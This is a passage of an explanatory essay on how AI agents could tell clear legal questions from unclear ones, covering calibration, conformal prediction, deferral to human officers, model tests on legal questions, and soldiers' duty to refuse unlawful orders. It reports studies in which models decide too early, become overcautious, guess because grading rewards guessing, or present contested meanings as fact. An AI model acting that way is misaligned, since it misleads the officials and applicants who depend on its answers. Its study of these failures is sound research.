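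Whether a case counts as clear also depends on the cost of a referral. With either town's error costs, the agent would stop referring anything if a referral cost more than about 3.33, because either permitting or refusing would always have a lower expected cost. So if the officer went on long leave and the wait raised the cost of a referral to 4, the courier's cargo bike would count as a clear case.

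*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a referral cost that can vary by case. The family that wants to bring a grandmother to a wedding on Saturday loses more by waiting than the courier does. Suppose their referral cost is 3. In the first town, the agent would now refuse at a probability of 0.75 or below, so it would turn the family away even if their request was 70% likely to be lawful. That seems perverse. The obvious remedy is to raise the cost of wrongly refusing them as well, but then somebody has to judge how bad a refusal would be for this family.

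### What calibration guarantees

Chow's rule takes the probabilities as given. They are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the system's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the rulings it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. Engineers test this on cases whose answers they know. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy.

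A system can be calibrated without using any information about the individual case. In a widely used test set of 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, the court found a violation in 89.8%. A program that gave every case an 89.8% chance of a violation would be perfectly calibrated on that set. If an error were treated as ten times as bad as a referral, the confidence threshold would be 90% and the program would refer every case. If an error were treated as nine times as bad, the threshold would drop to about 88.9% and the program would find a violation in every case.

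Researchers measure how well a system separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. A selective classifier is a system that can decline to answer. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides, and its risk is the error rate among those. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers risk if the system's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, which is not guaranteed. One early algorithm could learn the best strategy for declining, but *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* notes that it assumed there was a strategy that made no errors on the cases it accepted.

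Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, tested selective classifiers on about 11,000 Strasbourg cases. Among the language models they used, all far smaller than today's, the larger ones tended to be more accurate but also more overconfident. The researchers do not advocate using such systems in courts. They warn that the Strasbourg court often finalises its statement of the facts only when it knows the outcome, so a program may pick up hints about the outcome that an applicant's own papers would not contain.

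### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold that meets a target the council has chosen, such as 90%. Suppose the officer has decided 99 requests. For each one, the council's programmer notes the probability the agent gave to the wrong answer. She sorts these 99 figures from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, which is 0.70. From then on, the agent keeps any answer it gives a probability of at least 0.30. If it gives 0.80 to permitting and 0.20 to refusing, it keeps only "permit" and permits the request. If it gives 0.60 and 0.40, it keeps both answers and refers the request.

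The remaining answers will include the right one at least 90% of the time, however poor the agent's probabilities are, provided the new request is exchangeable with the old ones. Exchangeable means roughly that the new request comes from the same mix of cases, so any of the 100 could equally well have come last. An amendment to the by-law or a new kind of electric runabout would break this assumption.

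The 90% covers all of the system's predictions, so its accuracy on the cases it decides alone can be lower. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports a medical example, in which a program predicted from electrical recordings of the womb whether a baby would come early. The program came close to its target of 90%, but 72.7% of its predictions named both outcomes. Those predictions could not be wrong, so all the errors fell among the 27.3% that named only one. If the program had met its target exactly, 10 predictions in 100 would have been wrong, which is more than a third of the 27 or so that gave a definite answer.

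### Two tests on legal questions

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka 2026) avoids this problem by limiting the error rate among the cases that the system decides alone. Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested the method on the 1,000 Strasbourg cases. With a target accuracy of 95%, the system decided 14% of them, got 96.8% of those right and left the other 86% to people. An ordinary conformal method decided about twice as many but got only 85.9% of them right. With a target of 90%, Saka's system decided about 20% of the cases.

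The guarantee was much weaker for the rarer outcome, in which the court found no violation. When Saka repeated the test with 200 random divisions of the data, the system missed its accuracy target for that outcome in 46% of them. Rare kinds of case cause trouble for any such method. Even if the town's agent had made no mistakes about quad bikes, the council would need 59 decided requests about them to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on such requests was below 5%.

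Saka had language models score only 200 cases, so the figures for 1,000 cases apparently come from a program that just counts words. On those 200, the program ranked cases by likelihood of a violation about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did. A case could therefore pass the threshold because its vocabulary resembles that of earlier cases. This poses a difficulty for Dworkin's claim that a judge must interpret the law before she can tell whether it is clear, since a program that understands nothing can sort cases with some success. But the program could not give an applicant a legal reason why her case was clear, which the European court requires of judges who decline to refer a question.

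In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several language models debated questions in eight subjects, including law. A conformal method let them settle a question only when a single answer remained. In law they settled 6.2% of the questions, with 90.0% accuracy, and left 93.8% to people. Stopping whenever the models agreed was up to 22 percentage points less accurate, so agreement among models is poor evidence that a question is clear. Across all subjects, the models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer 586 times. The conformal method flagged 81.9% of these errors and simple confidence thresholds flagged about 80%, so little would apparently be lost by using the simpler method.

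In both tests, people would still have most of the work, which would disappoint a court that wanted to clear its backlog.

### What makes an answer right

Calibration, selective classification and conformal prediction all depend on past cases with known answers, which engineers call labels. For some questions, a fact determines whether the label is correct. One such question is who owned the car in Casey and Niblett's example, where a cyclist is injured swerving to avoid a speeding car. Software reads a blurred licence plate and gives an 80% chance that the car belonged to Xavier, a delivery driver.

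The delivery company's liability also depends on whether Xavier was its employee or an independent contractor. Software trained on earlier judgments might give an 80% chance that a court would call him an employee. Casey and Niblett interpret this as a forecast that courts would do so in 80 of 100 such cases. They argue that the forecast has no correct answer behind it, unlike the blurred plate, which belonged to a real car. If a court treated the 80% as a ruling, it would change the result in 20 of the 100 cases. With a threshold of 95%, it would change at most five.

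Where no court has ruled, a label could record what most annotators think, what a court would probably decide, or the best reading of the law. The choice affects which cases count as clear.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating a system against majority votes can make its confidence less accurate when annotators disagree. The paper uses an artificial data set with three groups of examples. Annotators agreed about two groups but split 70 to 30 over the third, where the label recorded only the majority's answer. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error measured against these labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but it increased the error measured against the annotators' actual answers from 6.26% to 9.64%, because it made the system more confident about the examples that had split the annotators. Conformal prediction has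 a similar weakness. According to *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), when the past cases carry majority labels, the method's sets of answers include a randomly chosen annotator's answer less often than promised.

Suppose 70 of 100 residents think a cargo bike is a vehicle. An agent calibrated on the majority answer could report nearly 100% confidence, pass the 95% threshold and turn the courier away. An agent calibrated on each resident's answer would report about 70% and refer him to the officer. The council's threshold is the same in both cases, so whoever prepared the labels has decided whether the request is clear.

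The outcome of a case also can fail to show whether the judges agreed. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected judges' votes from the Strasbourg court, where a chamber of seven judges decides by majority. A four-to-three ruling gives a program the same label as a unanimous one. Judges split on only about 7% of the 17,604 claimed violations that the researchers examined, and often only one judge dissented. The confidence of the models they tested matched the distribution of votes only to a limited extent, so high confidence was a weak sign that the judges had agreed. The researchers' analysis suggests that the judges disagreed mainly because of the social and political context of cases.

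A system that learns to predict rulings will also learn to repeat the mistakes in them. A system trained on labels from the department that ran Robodebt could have been well calibrated against those labels and almost certain that averaging a person's annual income gave good evidence of a debt.

Someone who believes, like Chief Justice Roberts, that a statute has a single best meaning could ask for labels that record the best reading. But no archive contains such labels for undecided questions. Experts would have to work them out, and if the experts disagreed, the designers would have to choose between them. The agent's calibration would then measure how well it matched the designers' choice.

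A single confidence score also doesn't show why a case is unclear. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) makes this point about language models that check factual claims, where the evidence may be insufficient or conflicting. In the park example, the agent would not know from a score of 0.60 whether to ask the applicant for a missing fact or refer the request to the officer.

### Referring to an officer who may be wrong

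Chow's rule assigns a penalty to every referral but does not account for how well the person receiving the case decides such cases. A method called learning to defer takes this into account. Engineers train the system on records of how a human decided similar cases, and it refers a case when the human is likely to do better by enough to justify the referral.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 10 and a referral as a loss of 1. If the officer is wrong 5% of the time, his mistakes add an average of 0.5 to the loss from each referral, and the confidence the agent needs to rule on a case itself drops from 90% to 85%. If he is wrong about electric scooters 30% of the time, his mistakes add 3, and the agent should rule on scooters whenever it is at least 60% likely to be right. At best, setting thresholds this way lowers the total loss from errors and referrals on average, provided that new cases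 resemble those in the records and the officer keeps deciding as he did before.

The method needs labels from a source other than the officer. If his own rulings are the labels, he is by definition never wrong, and the agent cannot learn that the officer misjudges scooters. If a court or a panel of lawyers supplies the labels, the council has chosen a different authority on what the by-law means.

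Learning to defer also treats the officer as a second predictor, whose accuracy can be compared with the agent's. But in a routing scheme, he receives the unclear cases because the council authorised him to decide them. If the by-law leaves a question open, there may be no right answer for either of them to predict. An agent that keeps such a case because the officer has a poor record is making a choice that the council gave to him.

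### Who gets referred

A threshold that is the same for everyone can still affect groups differently. Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence on 1,000 requests, 900 about ordinary cars and bikes and 100 from disabled residents with unusual mobility machines. It is right about 873 of the 900 and 77 of the 100, or 950 of the 1,000, so overall it is perfectly calibrated. But it is wrong about 3% of the ordinary requests and 23% of those from disabled residents. An agent with accurate confidence for each group would refer all 100 of the disabled residents' requests to the officer, and those residents would wait while other people got an answer at once.

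*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) asks whether such a threshold could be unlawful in the United Kingdom. Its two hypothetical examples are a lender and a judge who consult software before deciding. The software withholds predictions that are too uncertain, and the human decides without them. No case goes to a different decision-maker, as it would in a routing scheme, but the threshold still divides people between two procedures. Lenders often have less data on groups they have rarely served, so predictions about those groups tend to be less certain. Two people equally likely to repay a loan may then be treated differently, with one waiting longer and depending more on which loan officer opens the file.

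The Equality Act 2010 forbids treating someone worse because of characteristics such as race or disability. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that a confidence threshold would break this rule, because uncertainty has many causes and is not a close enough stand-in for belonging to a protected group. They think a claim of indirect discrimination is more plausible. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

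The lender could answer that it wanted to avoid mistakes. It would have to show that people make fewer mistakes than the software in uncertain cases, but Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than chance or favour people who are better off. The lender would also have to explain why it did not choose a less harmful option, such as recalibrating the software, setting separate thresholds for different groups, or showing the prediction with a warning. The researchers prefer the warning on legal grounds but do not claim to know whether it would improve decisions.

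British public bodies must also consider equality before they adopt a system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased, even though nobody had proved that it was. A British town that bought an agent without asking how well it was calibrated for disabled applicants would run a similar legal risk.

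Raising the threshold for mobility machines would reduce errors but lengthen waits, and lowering it would do the opposite. The council could also pay for a second officer. It cannot determine which of these options is fairest by measuring the agent's accuracy.

### What the number takes out of the agent's hands

A published threshold has advantages over the practice under Chevron, where judges each chose their own. The same threshold applies to everyone in the town, and residents can vote out councillors who set it badly. An auditor can run last year's requests through the agent again and count the errors. Saka suggests that a court or law firm could write a minimum accuracy into its policy and show a regulator or insurer that the system meets it. The agent also cannot raise the threshold for an applicant because of who he is or what he wants.

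This answers the critic's objection about the threshold, because the council made that value judgment when it set the costs. But the threshold is only one of the five places where a value could enter, and the number doesn't settle the other four.

A 95% confidence threshold leaves the meaning of "clear" open, because "95% likely to be right" means different things depending on whether the labels come from a court, the officer or a majority of residents. The choice of labels also determines the reference group. The threshold doesn't specify which materials the agent should read either, and reading the disability statute could move a case about a motorised wheelchair across the threshold.

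A confidence threshold also doesn't settle what happens to applicants while they wait, although that affects where the threshold should be. If the courier may ride through the park until the officer replies, waiting does him no harm, so referrals do less harm and Chow's rule counts more cases as unclear. If he has to stay out, referrals do more harm and the agent should decide more cases itself.

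Even the threshold is settled only if the stakes are the same for everyone. Doerfler argues that people should want more evidence when more is at stake, which suggests that the agent should not assume the same stakes for the family with the wedding as for the courier. If the agent estimates the stakes from each letter, it makes a value judgment every time. The council could instead assign stakes in advance to a few kinds of request, such as medical visits and weddings, but the agent would then have to decide whether a golden anniversary party counts as a wedding.

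## Tests of language models on clear and unclear legal questions

A council that has set a threshold still needs to know whether its agent can recognise an unclear request. Researchers can test this most easily with missing facts. They write a complete case and delete a fact the law requires, so they know that any ruling on what remains is premature. They have no similar way to make a word unclear. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that there is no uncontroversial answer to mark a model against where competent experts are likely to disagree. Tests about the meaning of rules therefore mostly measure whether a model's answers stay the same, or whether they match people's.

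### Deciding before the facts are in

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefit in Colorado, using guidance that the state's labour department uses to train its officials. In 56% of the questions, they left out one to four facts that an official would need, so the right response was to ask for more information. The rest were complete. The researchers gave four AI systems the same statutes and guidance with each question, and later retested three of them with detailed instructions to answer "inconclusive" if a critical fact was missing.

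| System | Complete cases right, short prompt | Incomplete cases recognised, short prompt | Complete cases right, detailed prompt | Incomplete cases recognised, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

With the short prompt, the systems recognised on average only 15% of the incomplete cases as incomplete. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of 139 such cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. But the short prompt included an instruction to give a "clear determination" and no mention of withholding one, so the scores were low partly because the systems followed the instruction. A town would presumably tell its agent that it may refer a request.

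The detailed prompt helped, but GPT 5.2 then became too cautious and got fewer of the complete cases right. To avoid this trade-off, the researchers built a system called SPEC, which splits the work between several instances of a model:

1. One instance lists everything the law and the guidance require.
2. A second compares the list with the case. It marks each requirement as satisfied, quoting the relevant passage, or as unaddressed.
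3. A third reviews both steps and asks whether any gap could change the outcome. If so, the system withholds a decision and names the missing information.

SPEC was right in 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete ones. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, the same model that had recognised 8% of the incomplete cases with the short prompt, so much of the failure came from how the researchers set up the task. The difference could matter even more in practice, because officials sought more facts in 87% of real claims, according to a study that Afane and colleagues cite. If the officials were right to do so and the error rates carried over, Sonnet with the short prompt would decide about 80 claims in every 100 too early, and SPEC about 10.

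The agency supplies the list of requirements, so most of the judgment about what counts as "enough facts" is made when the system is designed. The third instance must still judge, when it handles a case, whether an unstated fact can reasonably be inferred from the stated ones.

One of the questions concerns a worker who quit after her employer cut her pay from $35 an hour to $25. Under Colorado law, it matters whether the cut was unreasonable and whether she objected. SPEC can detect that the facts omit whether her colleagues took the same cut. Even with that fact supplied, the checklist doesn't settle whether the cut was unreasonable. The researchers acknowledge that they tested missing facts, not ambiguous rules, and that real files also contain conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance the parties dispute.

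### Asking a model what a word means

Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). The dispute was over whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline had been "landscaping", which his insurance covered. Newsom discussed the experiment in a concurring opinion, reasoning that models can usefully predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from everything from novels to gossip magazines. In a later case, the court had to decide whether "physically restrained" covered threatening someone with a gun. Newsom asked a model about that phrase too, and suggested more cautiously that models could supplement dictionaries.

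Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested Newsom's reasoning on 138 insurance scenarios that 1,338 Americans had already judged. In one, a minor accident damages a satnav, and the policy covers car "accessories". The researchers put each scenario to GPT-4 and 14 models that anyone can download, using nine versions of the question. Some versions only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was covered.

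These small changes could produce very different conclusions, and the models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's. A lawyer could therefore try several wordings and show the court only the one that favoured her client. Choi, who measured clarity with word similarities, tested 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and also found that models' answers were sensitive to wording. The insurance study can't show whether a model would have recognised an unclear case, because the models had to choose between two answers, whereas people could answer "can't decide".

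Models have also contradicted themselves when the wording stayed the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 questions from real disputes and repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win, using the setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible. The share of questions on which a model backed both sides ranged from about a tenth to a half. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. An expert who read some of the contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, which suggests some of the cases were close.

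If so, a council could treat unstable answers as a warning. Its agent could put each request to a model in five wordings and refer the request if the answers conflicted. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe a similar system for moderating online content. A model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to a post. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy.

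A stable answer is weaker evidence that a case is clear. A model might call the courier's cargo bike a vehicle every time, even if the town is evenly split on whether it is one. Making models more consistent would remove the warning that varying answers give, without making the by-law any clearer.

### How far readings of one rule diverge

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the elevator experiment, also measures disagreement between models. It uses 56 rules adapted from the principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five freely available models, all now old, judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

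For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%. Unanimity is a demanding measure of agreement, because a four-to-one split counts the same as a three-to-two split. Five independent judges who each gave the usual answer 87% of the time would still disagree in about half of cases.

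The researchers then tried 12 instructions on how to read a rule, mostly adapted from the principles that judges use to interpret statutes. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly, like a judge who follows the text, and another was to read it broadly, in light of its purpose. They tested the instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, without any instruction, but which instructions reduced it depended on the rule.

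A council could therefore make its agent more consistent by telling it how to read the by-law, but the council would then be taking a side in the dispute between Hart and Fuller. Without that instruction, the agent will interpret the by-law in whatever way its training led it to. The five models favoured broad readings on average but read some rules narrowly, and a council that changed its supplier might change its interpretation of the by-law without anyone noticing.

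The paper also tests whether rewriting a rule reduces disagreement. In this test, a single model applied each rule under all 12 instructions, and the researchers scored its disagreement with itself from 0, when all the verdicts matched, to 1, when they split evenly. Another model proposed new wordings. One rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version required it to "not promote or condone" them, and the average score fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The scores for the other four rules also fell sharply.

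Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But a chatbot that answers a factual question about medieval torture without condemning it follows the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. The rewrite seems to have removed disagreement partly by imposing the less demanding duty. Similarly, a council could end the argument over the electric cargo bike by replacing "vehicle" with "anything with a motor", but this would also ban motorised wheelchairs. The paper acknowledges that a more consistent rule may not be the one its drafters intended.

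### When a single answer hides a choice

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating such disagreement as noise. Reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, so in their view the models' disagreement about it reveals a real moral choice. If all five models had agreed, the choice would still exist but be harder to see.

The researchers use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model settles on one meaning of a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the process by which people would normally argue about it. One of their main examples is "landscaping", which could mean changing how land looks or maintaining its natural features. A trampoline might fit one meaning better than the other. The model replied that installing a trampoline "can be considered part of landscaping", though other prompts produced the opposite answer. The researchers say that such a reply presents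 a choice between meanings as a fact about English, which they call "normative smuggling".

Most critics of Newsom's experiment ask whether models report ordinary meaning accurately. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model, because the question may not have a single correct answer. Chief Justice Roberts, who thinks every statute has a single best meaning, would presumably disagree. The researchers set that debate aside, but they note that even most judges who stick to the text accept that it sometimes doesn't settle the case.

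A judge also has to choose one meaning of "landscaping", so the problem can't just be that a chatbot picks one. The stronger objection is about how the choice is made and defended. A judge is supposed to consider the competing meanings and publish reasons, which the losing party can attack on appeal. A chatbot's explanation may look similar, but nobody has to defend it. Newsom did at least publish his use of the model, so other lawyers could criticise it.

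The objection also depends on a judgment about clarity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit ambiguity collapse to words with several legitimate meanings and exclude words with one clearly correct sense. A critic must therefore decide that the request was unclear before accusing the park's agent of hiding a choice. She could fairly make that accusation about the cargo bike but hardly about the pickup. The paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how often models hide a choice, or how often they do so in cases that most people would call easy.

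Its suggested remedies include models that show several readings side by side. If the agent sent the officer two readings of "vehicle" with the arguments for each, he could see the choice and make it himself. But the agent would do this only for requests it had already recognised as unclear.

### Which answers count as reasonable

Newsom first thought it ludicrous to use language models to interpret legal texts, but later described himself as "a pretty firm 'maybe'", according to Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. Their study concerns the word "reasonable". They asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the reasonable number in 25 situations, 20 times each, and compared the answers with those of about 250 people. (Another 250 gave the ideal number instead.)

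The models' answers generally fell within the range of people's answers. In several cases, though, the models' typical answer was more favourable to the government or to companies than people's typical answer was.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
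| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Time for which a former employee may not work for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

An agency that used such a model to decide whether 60 days of detention was clearly reasonable might get a different answer from the public's, and the number alone wouldn't reveal any political leaning. But the researchers didn't design the questions to test for political leaning, and they describe the pattern as preliminary. At least one answer goes against the pattern, since models tended to name a lower price than people did for a permit to demonstrate in a public park.

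Some of the models' numbers may come from legislation. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice before a landlord enters a flat, and nearly every model gave that answer. If the models were repeating such rules, their answers differed from the public's because they reflected legislators' judgments. Whether that is a bias depends on whose idea of "reasonable" a court should use. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants.

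The park permit question also shows why agreement among models is a poor test of clarity. At least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while half of the people's answers were $75 or more away from the median. A council that polled models would conclude that the reasonable fee was clear and miss the wide disagreement among residents. Patel and colleagues describe the models as treating a flexible standard like a fixed rule. On immigrant detention, however, the models' answers varied more than people's did.

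### What better models could and could not settle

Language models can do very well when a legal question has a known answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a term from real contracts and asked lay readers, experienced lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice as often as chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%. When the researchers rewrote other parts of a contract, the models' predictions shifted to fit, so the models were not just reproducing standard terms.

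The study could check a model's interpretation because the parties had written down the answer. This responds to critics who say that nobody can make such a check because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. Accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had agreed on something unusual. This suggests a risk for routing schemes, because a model that expects ordinary terms may miss when the parties wanted something else.

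Arbel and Hoffman think models could probably also recover many terms that the parties never wrote but would have agreed on, except where the parties deliberately left a disagreement unresolved. In the park example, a model might reconstruct a lost page of the by-law about cargo bikes from the remaining pages, but it would have nothing to reconstruct if the councillors had left cargo bikes out because they couldn't agree about them.

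Better training might well stop language models from deciding too early. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which tests whether models decline to answer when the right legal authority is missing, cites an argument that models decide too early because of how they are graded. If a test gives credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting uncertainty, a model learns to guess. Developers can change how they grade, but without such a change, more capable models may not do better. A 2025 benchmark that Afane and colleagues cite found that larger models were no better at withholding answers, and that training models to reason made them worse at it.

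It is less certain whether models' confidence will come to reflect disagreement among lawyers. Xu and colleagues found a limited match between confidence and judges' votes, but they tested earlier models. There is little direct evidence about newer models, though researchers could collect it by having many lawyers answer the same questions.

Even if a future model could predict without error that 70% of the town's residents and 40% of its lawyers would call the cargo bike a vehicle, the council would still have to decide whose opinion counts and how much disagreement makes a request unclear.

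## Refusing unlawful orders, as soldiers must and law-following AI would

Armies have also had to decide whose opinion counts and how much doubt to allow. In most armies, a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order but should obey one whose legality is merely doubtful. This is a kind of routing scheme, but the agent in the park can wait for the officer's reply before acting on a doubtful request, while the soldier usually has to obey first.

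### Why doubt favours obedience

Under American military law, a soldier may infer that an order is lawful, and he disobeys it at his own risk unless it is patently illegal. Suppose a sergeant tells a private to pull down a farmer's fence, and the private half remembers a rule against damaging civilian property. If he obeys and a court later finds the order unlawful, he has a defence if he did not know it was unlawful and a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known either. If he refuses and the court finds the order lawful, he has committed an offence, so he has a reason to obey when he is unsure.

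Requiring soldiers to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders reflects a view about which mistake is worse. If "manifest" meant 95% likely to be unlawful, and the soldier could only obey or refuse, the rule would make sense if a wrongful refusal were 19 times as bad as wrongful obedience. That may be right for an order to destroy a fence during a battle, but it can hardly be right for an order to shoot a prisoner. A sensible test would require less certainty that the order is unlawful as the act gets worse.

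The phrase "ordinary sense and understanding" also sets a reference group, and soldiers have challenged that choice in court. Lieutenant William Calley, whom a court-martial convicted of murdering at least 22 Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, argued on appeal that the test should have been a person of the "commonest understanding", which would protect the least intelligent soldiers. The Court of Military Appeals upheld his conviction in 1973. The majority thought that an order to kill unresisting captives was plainly illegal by either test, though the choice between them may have mattered for other orders. One judge dissented because he thought the jury should have heard the more lenient test.

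### Kafr Qasim and the heart that is not stony

On 29 October 1956, at the start of the Suez war, the Israeli army brought forward the curfew in several Arab villages inside Israel to 5 p.m. Many villagers were out at work and did not know about the change. Major Shmuel Melinki of the border police told his officers to shoot anyone outdoors after that hour, including people on their way home. At Kafr Qasim, his men killed nearly 50 returning villagers, among them women and children.

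A military court rejected the defence of superior orders and convicted eight men in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order is marked as if by a black flag flying over it. He said its illegality must be apparent on its face, not only to legal experts, and must pierce the eye and revolt the heart, provided the eye is not blind and the heart is not stony or corrupt.

Revulsion could play either of two roles in Halevy's test. It might only help people notice illegality. The law of murder already forbade the killings, so an officer who knew that law could have recognized that they were illegal without feeling anything. Or revulsion might be part of what makes an order *manifestly* unlawful. Suppose an officer orders a driver to take out a lorry whose inspection certificate has expired. Anyone can read the date, so the illegality is plain, but it revolts nobody. The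 test seems not to cover this order, since Halevy set aside merely formal illegality. The second reading therefore fits better, and on that reading, whether an order is clearly unlawful depends partly on moral perception.

This supports the critic's claim that clarity judgments rest on values. But few people would contest the value that condemned the Kafr Qasim order, and there is some evidence that men in the same position saw the problem, since officers posted to other villages under the same curfew let returning workers through. They may have acted from pity without forming any opinion about the law, but under Halevy's test, pity is one sign that an order is clearly unlawful.

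The test is harder to apply when people react differently to the same order. A soldier who despises the villagers may feel nothing, and a pacifist may feel revulsion at every order to fire. Halevy dealt with the first soldier by specifying a heart that is not stony, so feeling nothing does not excuse him. Someone must then judge which hearts are stony, and a survey could not settle that because it would include people with stony hearts.

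The word "manifest" at least stops the regress, because an order is not manifestly unlawful if an ordinary person would need a lawyer to tell him whether it is. This resembles the self-revealing clarity that Bobzien describes, except that the test is whether an ordinary person would have doubts, not whether the soldier does.

### Article 33 and clarity by list

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a defendant can plead superior orders only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The article also provides that orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are manifestly unlawful. The drafters thus judged in advance that such orders are clearly unlawful, so the defence always fails for those crimes.

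The list does not include war crimes, so judges must decide case by case whether an order to commit one was manifestly unlawful. Oddly, the list therefore leaves out an order to shoot one captured soldier, which is about as plainly illegal as an order can be. Such an isolated killing is a war crime but not a crime against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. An order to bus villagers out of a district is harder to judge, because it may be part of a forcible deportation, which can be a crime against humanity, or of a lawful evacuation from a battle.

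The driver may be unable to tell which it is. If he knows nothing of any wider attack, he has not committed the listed crime, so applying the list to him is not unjust. But the list doesn't help him decide whether to start the engine. As under the Finnish and German statutes, someone still has to recognise the category, and here the driver must do it with only the information he has.

### What American troops say they would refuse

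In June 2025, Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and their colleagues surveyed 818 active-duty American troops. Only 9% said they would obey any order. When asked for examples of orders to refuse, 26% mentioned harming civilians, and fewer mentioned acts such as torturing prisoners. About a quarter wrote more generally of orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional.

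Asking whether an order is obviously wrong is a different test from asking whether it is obviously unconstitutional. A soldier applying the first relies on his conscience, while one applying the second needs some idea of what the constitution forbids. Soldiers may agree that they must refuse manifestly unlawful orders and still disagree about which orders those are.

A soldier's general answer about civilians also doesn't show how he would respond to a particular order. More than half of the troops surveyed said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. The share was 13 percentage points lower among those first asked to think about the duty to disobey. Both groups were subject to the same law, so some troops seem not to have considered whether the order was legal until prompted. A designer could make an AI agent check the legality of every action before taking it,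 which no army can make its soldiers do.

### Agents that would refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that designers build AI agents to refuse orders that break the law and to refuse to use illegal means for a lawful end. For example, an agent told to collect unpaid parking fines could send reminders but could not hack into a resident's bank account. *The Law-Following AI Framework* criticised this proposal for assuming that an agent can tell the letter of a law from its spirit.

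O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments. They think a state staffed by "AI henchmen", agents that stay loyal to their masters whatever the law requires, would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, gives part of the reason. A human official may hesitate because she fears prison or disgrace, or because of her own morality. An agent that merely does what its master intends has none of these restraints by default, so law-following design would have to supply the restraint that Halevy expected from the human heart.

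O'Keefe and colleagues want government agents to follow a broad set of legal requirements, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but not to obey every law with equal rigour. They care much more about murder than about jaywalking. They also think an agent should probably be able to take *some* actions that it predicts may be unlawful, because it is often hard to tell how a law applies. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they say the agent must determine whether an action "runs an undue risk of violating the law". They leave open how much risk is undue.

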